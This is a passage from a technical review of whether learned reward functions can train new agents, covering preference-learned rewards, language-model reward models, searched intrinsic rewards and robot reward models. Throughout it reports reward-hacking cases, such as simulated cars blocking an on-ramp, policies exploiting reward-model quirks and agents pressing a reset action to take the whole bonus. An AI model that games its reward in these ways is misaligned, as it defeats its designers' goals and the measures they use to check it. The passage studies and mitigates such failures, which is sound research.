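where R₁ and R₂ are the total learned rewards of the two segments. If the totals are 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will prefer segment 1 in 73% of comparisons. If they actually prefer it in 90%, training widens the gap from 1 to about 2.2. Behaviour that appears in no segment gets whatever reward the network happens to output.

The sampler's success is weak evidence that the reward will train a new agent. The sampler learned from a series of rewards and could already do the task by the time it got the last one. If that last reward scores clumsy behaviour inaccurately, the sampler is unaffected, but a new agent starts out clumsy and has to learn from those scores. Freezing the reward also removes a source of correction. During the original training, when the sampler drifted into bad behaviour with a high learned reward, that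 behaviour appeared in the next comparisons and the reward model could be updated to fix the error.

### More training for the sampler, worse rewards for new agents

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made relearning their main test. They trained new agents on each frozen reward and scored them on the true reward. Earlier researchers had run similar tests, but mostly in short sections of papers on other topics.

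Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, where the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program chose between segments at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The experimenters varied only how long the sampler trained in total, up to 8 million steps. The sampler trained for 20,000 steps per round when the total was 1 million, and for 160,000 when it was 8 million.

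For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each of the ten rewards. Samplers with more training earned higher true returns, as one would expect. The new agents showed the reverse: the longer the sampler had trained, the worse they did. An engineer who picked the reward whose sampler performed best would therefore have tended to pick a bad one for reuse. (The fifty new agents in each setting share ten rewards, so they amount to fewer than fifty independent results.)

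McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the comparisons. In one of the 8-million-step runs, the segments were concentrated at high true rewards, while in a 1-million-step run they were spread much more evenly from low to high. This makes sense because a sampler that gets 160,000 steps between rounds will soon run well, and most later comparisons will be between two good runs. The reward model then has few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to learn first.

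This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They did not run a direct test, which would either keep the long sampler training and add comparisons of poor behaviour, or keep the short training and remove those comparisons.

McKinney and colleagues also did not find the reversal in a simpler setting, a 10 × 10 grid where the agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach the lower right one. New agents did slightly better than the samplers, and training the sampler for longer did not significantly harm their performance. The longer training did make the learned reward less accurate, as its EPIC distance from the true reward, which ignores scale and potential-based shaping, began to grow after 400,000 steps. They suggest that in such a small grid, the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

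Another difference may matter as much: in the grid, the new agent's policy was calculated directly from the learned reward, so the agent never had to improve from random behaviour. If the HalfCheetah rewards failed because they guided untrained agents poorly, calculating the policy directly would have hidden that problem in the grid.

### False peaks and reward ensembles

A second grid, with 20 × 20 cells, produced a different kind of failure. A wall with a two-cell gap divided it into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room. The reward network received each cell as a separate input, so it had little basis for inferring the reward of an unvisited cell from its neighbours.

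With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The network had given some outside cells a higher reward than anything inside, so the best policy for that reward was to go to one of those cells and stay there. McKinney and colleagues then replaced the network with an ensemble of five, each trained on a different resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. Over 20 seeds, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so their performance alone would not have shown any reason to use an ensemble.

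Averaging works here because the agent looks for the highest predicted reward anywhere. Suppose the errors in 200 unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The largest error averages about 2.7σ. If five networks have independent errors, the standard deviation of their average is σ/√5, and the largest error falls to about 1.2σ. An inside cell that is better by 2σ would usually be predicted to have a lower reward than the most overestimated unvisited cell with one network, but a higher reward with five.

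Averaging five networks does not remove an error they all share. If they all learned from the same comparisons to associate leaning forward with speed, they may all overrate an agent that leans forward and falls. McKinney and colleagues used only single networks for the HalfCheetah rewards, so it is unknown whether averaging five would have prevented the reversal.

### A reward that also learns the dynamics

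Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had more success with reuse in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Their method, REED, trains the reward model on a second task. The model compresses the state and action into a list of features and uses them to predict a compressed version of the next state. The reward is a linear function of the same features. Because the prediction task needs no human labels, the features can be trained on every step the sampler takes, not only on the few segments that someone compared.

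REED helped a great deal when comparisons were scarce. In a simulated walking task with a two-legged robot and 50 comparisons, policies trained jointly with the learned reward earned 21% of the return of policies trained on the true reward. With REED, they earned 62% to 66%, depending on the version.

Metcalf and colleagues then tested the finished rewards by training new policies on them. On the two-legged walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward. On a four-legged robot with 200 comparisons, new policies trained on the REED reward matched the jointly trained ones, and with more comparisons they did better. They even learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. With ordinary preference rewards, new policies on the four-legged robot did worse, the same or better depending on the number of comparisons.

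The new policy could do better with a frozen reward than the jointly trained policy did with one that was still improving, because it had the finished reward from its first step. The joint policy spent its early training on rewards fitted to very few comparisons. Beating the joint policy is therefore easier than it sounds, though the same is not true of matching the true reward.

The evidence is limited to simulated locomotion and to the version of REED that makes predicted and actual features agree. On robot-arm tasks with numerical observations, this version often collapsed, giving every state the same features. A contrastive version, which is trained to pick the real next state out of several candidates, was more robust, but the published reuse comparison doesn't include it.

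### Repairing a reward instead of learning all of it

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, cite the relearning failures as a reason to test their own method on new agents. They start from a flawed reward written by a person and learn a correction g, so that the agent trains on

r = r_written + g.

This is the same additive form as in *Residual Reward Models*, but the comparisons are different. Each compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human drivers. To discourage unnecessary corrections, training includes a penalty that keeps g near zero when the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. When the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty applies only to the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward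 of the worse one.

In one task, the written reward for a fleet of self-driving cars was average speed, and the cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In another, the reward for an insulin controller put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. In a third, which involved setting pandemic lockdowns, the reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions.

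New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to optimal in all three tasks, averaged over three seeds. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained them for longer than the policies used in the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task, and eventually got worse in glucose monitoring. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used in the repair.

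The glucose agents failed in almost the opposite way to the HalfCheetah agents. The HalfCheetah agents seem to have failed because the preference comparisons included too little behaviour from agents early in training. The glucose agents did well at first and declined only after a lot of optimisation, perhaps because they reached exploits that had not appeared while the reward was being repaired. Training new agents for only the original number of steps would have missed this decline.

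The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | McKinney, HalfCheetah | Metcalf, walking robots | Hatgis-Kessell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One network | Three networks that also predict the next state | Written reward plus a learned correction |
| Behaviour compared | Random pairs from the sampler | Pairs on which the networks disagree, after an initial exploration phase | Current policy against a fixed reference policy |
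| New agents | Worse the longer the sampler had trained | From slightly worse to better than joint training | Near-optimal, with a late decline in glucose monitoring |

Both of the more successful designs kept the comparisons varied. Metcalf and colleagues used an exploration phase, which McKinney and colleagues left out, and this supplied some behaviour from before the robot could walk. In the repair study, half the trajectories came from a reference policy, so they did not improve as the current policy improved. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one changed the results very little, which also suggests that variety matters more than quality.

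Variety is probably not enough, though. The ordinary preference rewards that Metcalf and colleagues tested had the same exploration phase and three-network ensembles as REED, but still gave mixed results when reused. The written reward probably also helped in the repair study, because it gives a new agent some guidance even where there are no comparisons. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network in a small grid task, their method no longer reached near-optimal performance.

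### Language models: accurate rewards that train badly

Language-model developers routinely reuse preference rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, its written answer is the action, and the reward model scores that answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for instance, trained its model on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, and collected no preferences of its own. It had to choose its prompts carefully because the reward model scored answers to one set of complex instructions inconsistently.

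A new language-model policy starts from a model that already writes fluent answers, whereas a new HalfCheetah agent starts untrained. Most methods also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model. The reward model therefore needs to be accurate over a narrower range of behaviour. The greater danger is that the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The paper then tested reward models in two uses. One was best-of-16 sampling, in which the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated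 at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

They also used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts (9) | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but poor on the benchmark (3) | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
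| Same lineage, different prompts (2) | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage (3) | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Benchmark accuracy identified the very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50 it made almost no difference to PPO results, while the reward model's lineage made a large difference. The reward models in the bottom row were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. They had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, yet they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for reward models whose lineage matched the policy's. The model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced the smallest of these gains.

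In the bottom row, the same language model, Tulu, wrote the answers in both uses. The Llama-based reward models could evidently judge Tulu's answers, but they failed when Tulu began to change in response to their scores. Best-of-16 sampling cannot reveal this weakness because it never changes the policy. Similarly, a sampler's good performance does not rule out a reward that fails in relearning.

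The evidence for the lineage effect comes from a single policy and three reward models that share a parent. Malik and colleagues found the gap again when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they do not explain its cause. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new one from a suitable base, instead of reusing the finished model.

### Rewards that cross languages

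A mismatch between reward model and policy can also be harmless, or even useful. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them, without further training, to improve models that write in another. It tested this method on summarization in six languages and dialogue in three. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's output to the original's in more than 70% of comparisons.

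For summaries, outputs chosen by best-of-n sampling won 58.8% of comparisons judged by a large language model, averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

Sometimes a reward model from another language outperformed one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns superficial preferences for particular words. A Spanish policy can exploit the words that a Spanish reward model scores highly, but it will rarely write the German words that a German reward model scores highly. When they predicted reward scores from word counts alone, the counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model and the text shared a language and 63% when they didn't. The difference is consistent with their explanation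 but too small to be strong evidence for it.

As in *RewardBench 2*, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Wu and colleagues ranked source languages by how accurately their reward models judged target-language summaries, and by how much those models improved the policy. The two rankings correlated at only about 0.1.

These results are hard to reconcile with the lineage effect. A shared base model does not seem enough to explain Wu and colleagues' success. They built reward models and policies from the same multilingual base, but Tulu and Llama Instruct also share a base and differ only in their later training. The measures may account for some of the contrast, since Wu and colleagues asked judges which of two texts was better, while Malik and colleagues scored performance on tasks such as mathematics. The evidence for dialogue transfer also comes only from best-of-n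 sampling, where mismatched reward models did well in *RewardBench 2*. The summaries, however, improved with reinforcement learning too.

### Frozen or updated during training

Several 2026 studies of language models compare a fixed reward model with one that keeps learning as the policy changes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the two kinds began training with about the same accuracy, but the fixed one gradually became less accurate while the updated one stayed accurate. *CoRe* (2026) reports a similar problem in video generation, where the generator drifts away from the fixed reward model's training data, and proposes refitting the reward model on the generator's current output.

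*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the largest reported gain from updating the reward model. The researchers compared several schedules for training a 9-billion-parameter language model. In the offline schedule, they collected all the preferences on the starting model's answers, fitted a reward model, froze it and trained the policy. In the online schedule, they updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, using new preferences on the current policy's answers. Their full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 preferences to match the offline schedule with 200,000.

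That tenfold saving measures the combined effect of online updating and of using the algorithm's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. Early versions with online updating improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues fixed by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. A larger reward model, rather than people, provided both the preferences and the final evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would have looked like a better policy.

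Collecting new preferences costs money, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tried updating the reward model without them. The reward model scores a group of the policy's answers to each prompt and estimates the average score for that prompt. The update treats answers clearly above the average as good examples and answers clearly below it as bad ones, and pushes the scores of the two groups further apart. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the updated model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7% with the initial reward model, and 33.9% on Arena-Hard, up from 30.2%.

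These gains are modest, and the method has no outside information to correct the reward model's confident mistakes. If the average score for a prompt is 1 and the reward model gives a flattering but wrong answer a 3, the update treats that answer as a good example and raises its score relative to the rest. The method may still sharpen judgements that were already roughly right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on the same shortcuts.

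Updating a reward model with outside information can still do harm if that information is corrupt. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes tests, not involving language models, in which the reward the agent observes contains a bonus for cheating. A reward model that kept learning from this signal would learn the bonus, so the experimenters froze it after an early phase of training. Freezing was enough when the model had already captured the true reward. In a task called Absent Supervisor, it hadn't, so the policy exploited the model's errors and performance collapsed.

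Updating the reward model and restarting the policy are separate choices. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied systems that repeatedly collect new feedback, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Policies tended to exploit the reward model less over the rounds, though the improvement shrank each time. Restarting each round from the original language model was robust but limited how far the policy could develop. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had learned to exploit an early reward model. Restarting also tests, in every round, whether the reward model can train a new policy.

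## Learned and searched intrinsic rewards on held-out tasks

Preference learning fits a reward to people's choices, and researchers can only tell whether that reward can train a new agent by training one. Some researchers instead use this test to choose the reward. They train new agents on many candidate rewards and keep the one whose agents do best on the designer's objective. The result is an intrinsic reward, which helps the agent learn but does not define the task.

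### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward for a given learner, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments and an objective F. It is

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)],

where h is everything that happens while the learner trains on reward r in an environment from the distribution. If the candidates include the objective itself, the optimal reward cannot do worse on average, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. But this holds only for the same learner and the same distribution of environments, so it does not guarantee transfer.

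Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The objective counts only the steps on which the animal has just eaten, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. This penalised thirst by 0.04, even though the objective gives nothing for drinking. Reward functions that made drinking too attractive left the animal too little time to eat.

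The animal needs water in every grid, but the water's location varies. The reward encoded the need for water, and each new agent learned the location for itself, which makes the reward reusable across grids.

A perfect learner would not need the help because it would work out that drinking makes eating possible. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan in a grid where reaching food required a plan of at most eight steps. Changing the reward helped agents that could plan ahead by fewer than eight steps, but did nothing for agents that could not plan at all or could plan eight steps or more.

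They also ran an early transfer test. In one world, the agent could not tell apart two dark cells in the middle, and in another, a fan blew it backwards in a way its model could not represent. The best reward in each world steered the agent away from places where its model made errors. In the windy world, the agent earned 0.0782 per step with the dark world's best reward, compared with 0.0806 with the windy world's own best reward and 0.0335 with the plain objective, so the transferred reward kept 95% of the gain. Both worlds exposed the same weakness in the same agent, though, so a learner with different weaknesses might have gained less.

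### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

Trying every candidate reward is feasible only when a reward consists of a few numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to produce the reward. They trained it over many "lifetimes", each of which starts with a random policy and a new task and lasts for many episodes. The policy learns only from the network's reward, and the network learns to maximise the total environment reward over the lifetime.

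To improve the network, they calculate how a small change in its parameters η would have changed the policy's parameters θ, and how that would have changed the lifetime return G. The gradient is

E[G · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) · ∇_η θ].

The middle factor is the effect of the policy on the choice of action, and the last is the effect of the reward on the policy. For example, if a higher reward for visiting object A makes visits to A more likely, and lifetimes with more visits to A have higher returns, the update raises the reward for A. CenRA's reward agent never calculates the effect of the reward on the policy, because it treats the policy as part of its environment. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, so Zheng and colleagues follow this effect through only five updates and use a second network to estimate the remaining return.

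In one of their tasks, Random ABC, a small room contains three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward encouraged new agents to avoid B throughout, try A and C in the first few episodes, and then return to whichever was better. The reward network's input includes the history of the current lifetime, so even with frozen parameters its output adapts to the environment rewards the agent has found, unlike that of frozen modules that score only the current state and action.

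Zheng and colleagues then used the learned reward on agents unlike those in its training. In the first test, the left and right actions swapped effects, as did up and down. In the second, the agents gained four diagonal moves. In the third, they learned with Q-learning instead of the actor-critic method used in reward training. The reward helped the new agents learn in all three tests.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two ways of transferring a policy. MAML learns starting parameters that adapt to a new task after a few updates, and RL² learns a policy with a memory that spans the whole lifetime. When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward, because it could already navigate in the first episode while the other agents began with random movements. When the directions were swapped in Random ABC, both policy-transfer methods did poorly. They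 could not apply either method to agents with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. Knowledge of what to do takes longer to affect behaviour, because an agent has to learn from it first, but it can remain valid when the actions change. Not every reward captures this kind of knowledge. The inferred reward in the rewired corridor failed because it scored the buttons themselves. According to Zheng and colleagues, their own reward transferred because it rewarded changes of state, whichever action caused them.

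In all these tests, the agents' goals came from the same distribution as in training. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) tested a similar reward network on new kinds of task in Meta-World. They trained the network itself by reinforcement learning, with detailed rewards as its objective, but on test tasks it received only a sparse success signal. Each new policy had 4,000 steps to learn.

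When only the position of the goal or object changed, the learned reward worked as well on test tasks as on training tasks, and policies succeeded more often with it than with Meta-World's own detailed reward. On five kinds of task absent from training, such as pulling a lever, the new policies still improved but succeeded considerably less often than on the training tasks. These averages, which come from only three training runs of the network, suggest that a reward can carry over to new goal or object positions much more easily than to a new kind of task.

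### A searched reward on one held-out task

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) returned to searching over a few numbers, which makes it possible to see what behavior the reward encourages. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and objects. Metoyer registered the search procedure and the main statistical tests in a public repository before searching, so the results could not influence the choice of tests.

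The reward tracks four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. Each event has a "need" h between 0 and 1, which starts every episode at 0.5. At each step, the need grows by a refill rate g, and the event reduces it by a relief s:

h′ = clip(h + g − s·e, 0, 1),

where e is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The total drive is V(h) = Σ w h², with a weight w for each event. The agent trains on the environment reward plus

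r_int = V(h) − V(h′),

so it earns a bonus when the drive falls and pays a penalty when it rises.

A candidate reward therefore consists of twelve numbers. Metoyer tried 120 candidates with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates its samples around earlier successes, and another 120 chosen at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents with PPO on two source tasks, with three seeds per task. In DoorKey, the agent takes a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. In UnlockPickup, it unlocks a door and picks up an object. Each candidate's score was the area under the learning curve, calculated as the average success rate over training. Metoyer retested the best three candidates from each method with new seeds and kept one from each method.

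The table shows the reward selected from the CMA-ES candidates. The last column gives the bonus for an event at the start of an episode, calculated from the formula.

| Event | Weight | Relief | Steps to refill fully | First event pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 258 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | Never refills | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | Never refills | 0.24 |
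| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | Never refills | 0.10 |

For example, the first pickup reduces its need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16. A second pickup gives no reward, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. Such loops occurred in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), which used a similar hand-designed reward with needs for exploring, grasping and opening. When those needs refilled in 30 steps, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents ended up repeating pickups or door toggles.

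The held-out task was KeyCorridorS3R2, in which the agent must find a key in a side room, unlock another door and pick up a target object. Metoyer compared the two searched rewards with the hand-designed one, with no added reward, and with a novelty bonus for views the agent had rarely seen in the episode. Each entry averages the results of 20 new agents, each trained for 2 million steps. An agent counts as solving the task if its success rate near the end of training was at least 90%.

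| Added reward | DoorKey (source) | UnlockPickup (source) | KeyCorridor (held out) | Agents that solved KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Selected from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Selected from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

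The CMA-ES reward clearly transferred. It beat the first three alternatives on the held-out task in all the registered tests, although most of its agents had not mastered the task by the end of training. Selection seems to have mattered more than the four events alone. On the source tasks, the 120 random candidates averaged about 0.14, no better than agents with no added reward. Metoyer did not run an unselected candidate on the held-out task, so there is no direct measure of how much selection helped there.

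Scores on the source tasks were a poor guide to transfer. The random-search reward did slightly better than the CMA-ES reward when Metoyer retested the finalists (0.632 against 0.596), and the two did not differ significantly on either source task in the final evaluation. Yet the CMA-ES reward did much better on KeyCorridor. This may be because it gives 0.16 for the first pickup and 0.24 for the first drop, while the random-search reward gives about 0.01 for the first pickup and slightly penalises drops. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so in KeyCorridor it has to pick up the key and later drop it before taking the target.

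### Was the door bonus spent on the wrong door?

The hand-designed reward did best on KeyCorridor, but it had information about the task that the searched rewards lacked. In that task, its grasping need responded only to picking up a key, and its opening need responded only to the door that started out locked. Metoyer suggests that this explains the gap. The searched reward gives a bonus for the first toggle of any door, and KeyCorridor has several doors. If the agent opens a side room to look for the key, it uses up the bonus, and unlocking the locked door brings no further bonus. Under the hand-designed reward, the opening need keeps growing until the agent opens the locked door.

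The size of the bonus could also matter. The hand-designed opening need has a weight of 1 and grows by 1/160 per step, so it reaches its maximum after 80 steps. Opening the locked door then gives a reward of about 1, roughly ten times the searched reward's toggle bonus. The agent loses 0.75 while the need grows, but it gets a strong signal when it opens the right door.

Metoyer did not test the wrong-door hypothesis, and the saved records do not include which doors the agents opened. A useful test would give the searched reward the same locked-door event without changing its weights or refill rates, and another would let the hand-designed reward respond to any door. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward used general events, it scored 0.073 against the searched reward's 0.349. That fits the idea that task-specific events gave the hand-designed reward its advantage on KeyCorridor,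 but the tasks differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

The transfer result comes from one author's experiments on one held-out task, using one learner with one set of training settings. Like both source tasks, the held-out task involves a key and a locked door, so it tests a longer version of a familiar sequence. The search also required a lot of experience, with 1,560 training runs totaling about 3.1 billion steps, compared with 2 million for each new agent.

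### An action that resets the drives

In the second test, Metoyer changed MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally has no effect in these tasks, so that it set all four needs to zero. Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents with the CMA-ES reward. The reset had not been available during the search for that reward.

The average area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286, so the searched reward had become worse than none. (That last comparison uses different seeds and was not one of the registered tests.)

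The formula explains how the reward lost its value as guidance. Over an episode, the intermediate drives cancel, so the bonuses add up to V(h₀) − V(h_T), where h₀ and h_T are the needs at the start and end. All the weights are positive, so V cannot fall below zero, and the total cannot exceed

V(h₀) = 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64.

Normally, the agent has to see new views, pick something up, drop it and open a door to collect the full 0.64, and these events lead it towards the solution. If it presses the reset on the first step, it gets the full amount immediately. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill, so the key and door earn no bonus for the rest of the episode, and the agent has to find the goal with almost no guidance.

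Losing the guidance alone does not explain why agents did worse than those with no added reward. The need for new views still refills, which produces small penalties and offsetting rewards unrelated to the key or door, and pressing the reset uses steps. Either could interfere with learning, but Metoyer did not separate these effects.

Even with the reset, reaching the goal earns more than failing. The shortest DoorKey solution has a median length of 17 steps and receives about 0.98 from the environment. An agent that presses the reset once and then takes this route earns about 1.6 before discounting, while an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.64. If the needs count as part of the state, the drive reward is close to potential-based shaping with Φ = −V. It differs only in how it treats discounting and the needs left at the end of an episode. As in the corridor, a reward can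 leave the best policy unchanged and still make it hard to learn.

The agents' behaviour also looks like a failure to learn. Near the end of training, they pressed the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected if they chose among the seven actions at random, and their other choices were still quite random. Yet they collected an average bonus of 0.637 per episode, compared with 0.592 for agents without the reset, so anyone monitoring only this added reward would have thought the reset had helped.

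The hand-designed reward had failed in the same way in Metoyer's earlier study. Without a reset action, 71 of 80 DoorKey agents solved the task, but with one, only 2 of 80 did. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 agents tested solved the task, although they learned more slowly than agents without the action. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 did.

Zheng and colleagues had also added diagonal moves without retraining the reward, and it still worked. Those moves gave the agent new ways to reach the objects, whereas Metoyer's reset let it change the needs used to calculate the reward. A module can therefore keep working when the agent's body or controls change, but fail if the agent gains control over the module's input.

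Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used to select a reward. With this formula, however, selection would have a limited effect. A reset at the start earns a reward of 0.25 times the sum of the weights, so the search could eliminate that reward only by offsetting the positive weights with negative ones. It could also shrink all the weights, but that would weaken the useful bonuses too. A penalty for each press avoids this tradeoff, provided the designer knows which action to penalize.

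## General robot reward models on tasks they have not seen

Metoyer's searched rewards responded only to a few events in small grid worlds. A general robot reward model instead takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and estimates the robot's progress or whether it succeeded. A designer can use the model as a zero-shot reward for a new task just by writing a new instruction.

These systems start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on large amounts of text, images and video that can answer questions about a video. Unlike DrS, they receive no stage indicators and must estimate progress from the images.

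### Turning a vision-language model into a reward

The cheapest approach is to use the VLM as it is. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give it the video so far and a statement that the robot completes the instruction, then ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the log-probability that the model answers "True":

r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

Across 150 successful recordings, the score averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with another task's instruction. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 0.19 and 0.006, so the score depends on the instruction.

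Reading the probability means the model doesn't have to generate a number, which open VLMs do badly. When researchers prompted Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, for a progress value for each frame of a shuffled video, the values had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the true order. TOPReward reached 0.94 with the same VLM.

Other systems train the VLM specifically to provide rewards. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) trains one to score a complete attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) trains three versions of a VLM to answer one question each: how far the task has progressed, whether it is complete, and which of two frames is closer to the goal.

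*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds small output networks to a four-billion-parameter VLM. It inserts a marker after each video frame, and the output networks convert the VLM's internal features at that marker into a progress estimate and a probability of success. These features depend only on the instruction and the frames up to that point, so Robometer can score an attempt while the robot is still moving.

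### Why Robometer needs failed attempts

Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 entries from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. There are fewer separate recordings than entries, because some recordings appear several times with different camera views or for different parts of a long task. In one source, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries. About 13% of the entries come from sources that include both successes and failures.

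Training minimises the sum of three losses,

L = L_prog + L_pref + L_succ.

The progress loss uses successful demonstrations and assumes that progress rises steadily with time, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. The success loss trains the model to separate frames before completion from frames after it. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and picks the better attempt. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2.

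The progress loss alone has an easy shortcut. In a successful demonstration, elapsed time predicts progress perfectly, so a model can do well while ignoring both the instruction and the object. Failed attempts would expose this shortcut, but they are hard to label. If a robot lifts a mug, drops it and picks it up again, it isn't obvious what the progress score should be at each moment. A comparison only requires knowing which attempt was better, so Liang and colleagues built three kinds of pair:

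- A successful attempt and a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. This lets the model learn from failures that have no progress labels.
- A demonstration and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards. The progress target falls during the reversed part, so counting frames gives the wrong answer.
- Attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The attempt at the other task has a progress target of zero throughout, however competent it looks.

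Each model was tested on ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. On scenes absent from training, τ was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 with comparisons but no failed recordings, and 0.64 with both comparisons and failed recordings. Removing the rewound videos from the full method lowered τ to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of pair.

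The comparisons improve the reward indirectly, because a policy trains on the progress estimate, which the preference loss affects only through shared features. The model processes both videos together. When Liang and colleagues instead scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, τ fell to 0.33.

### Scores on unseen scenes

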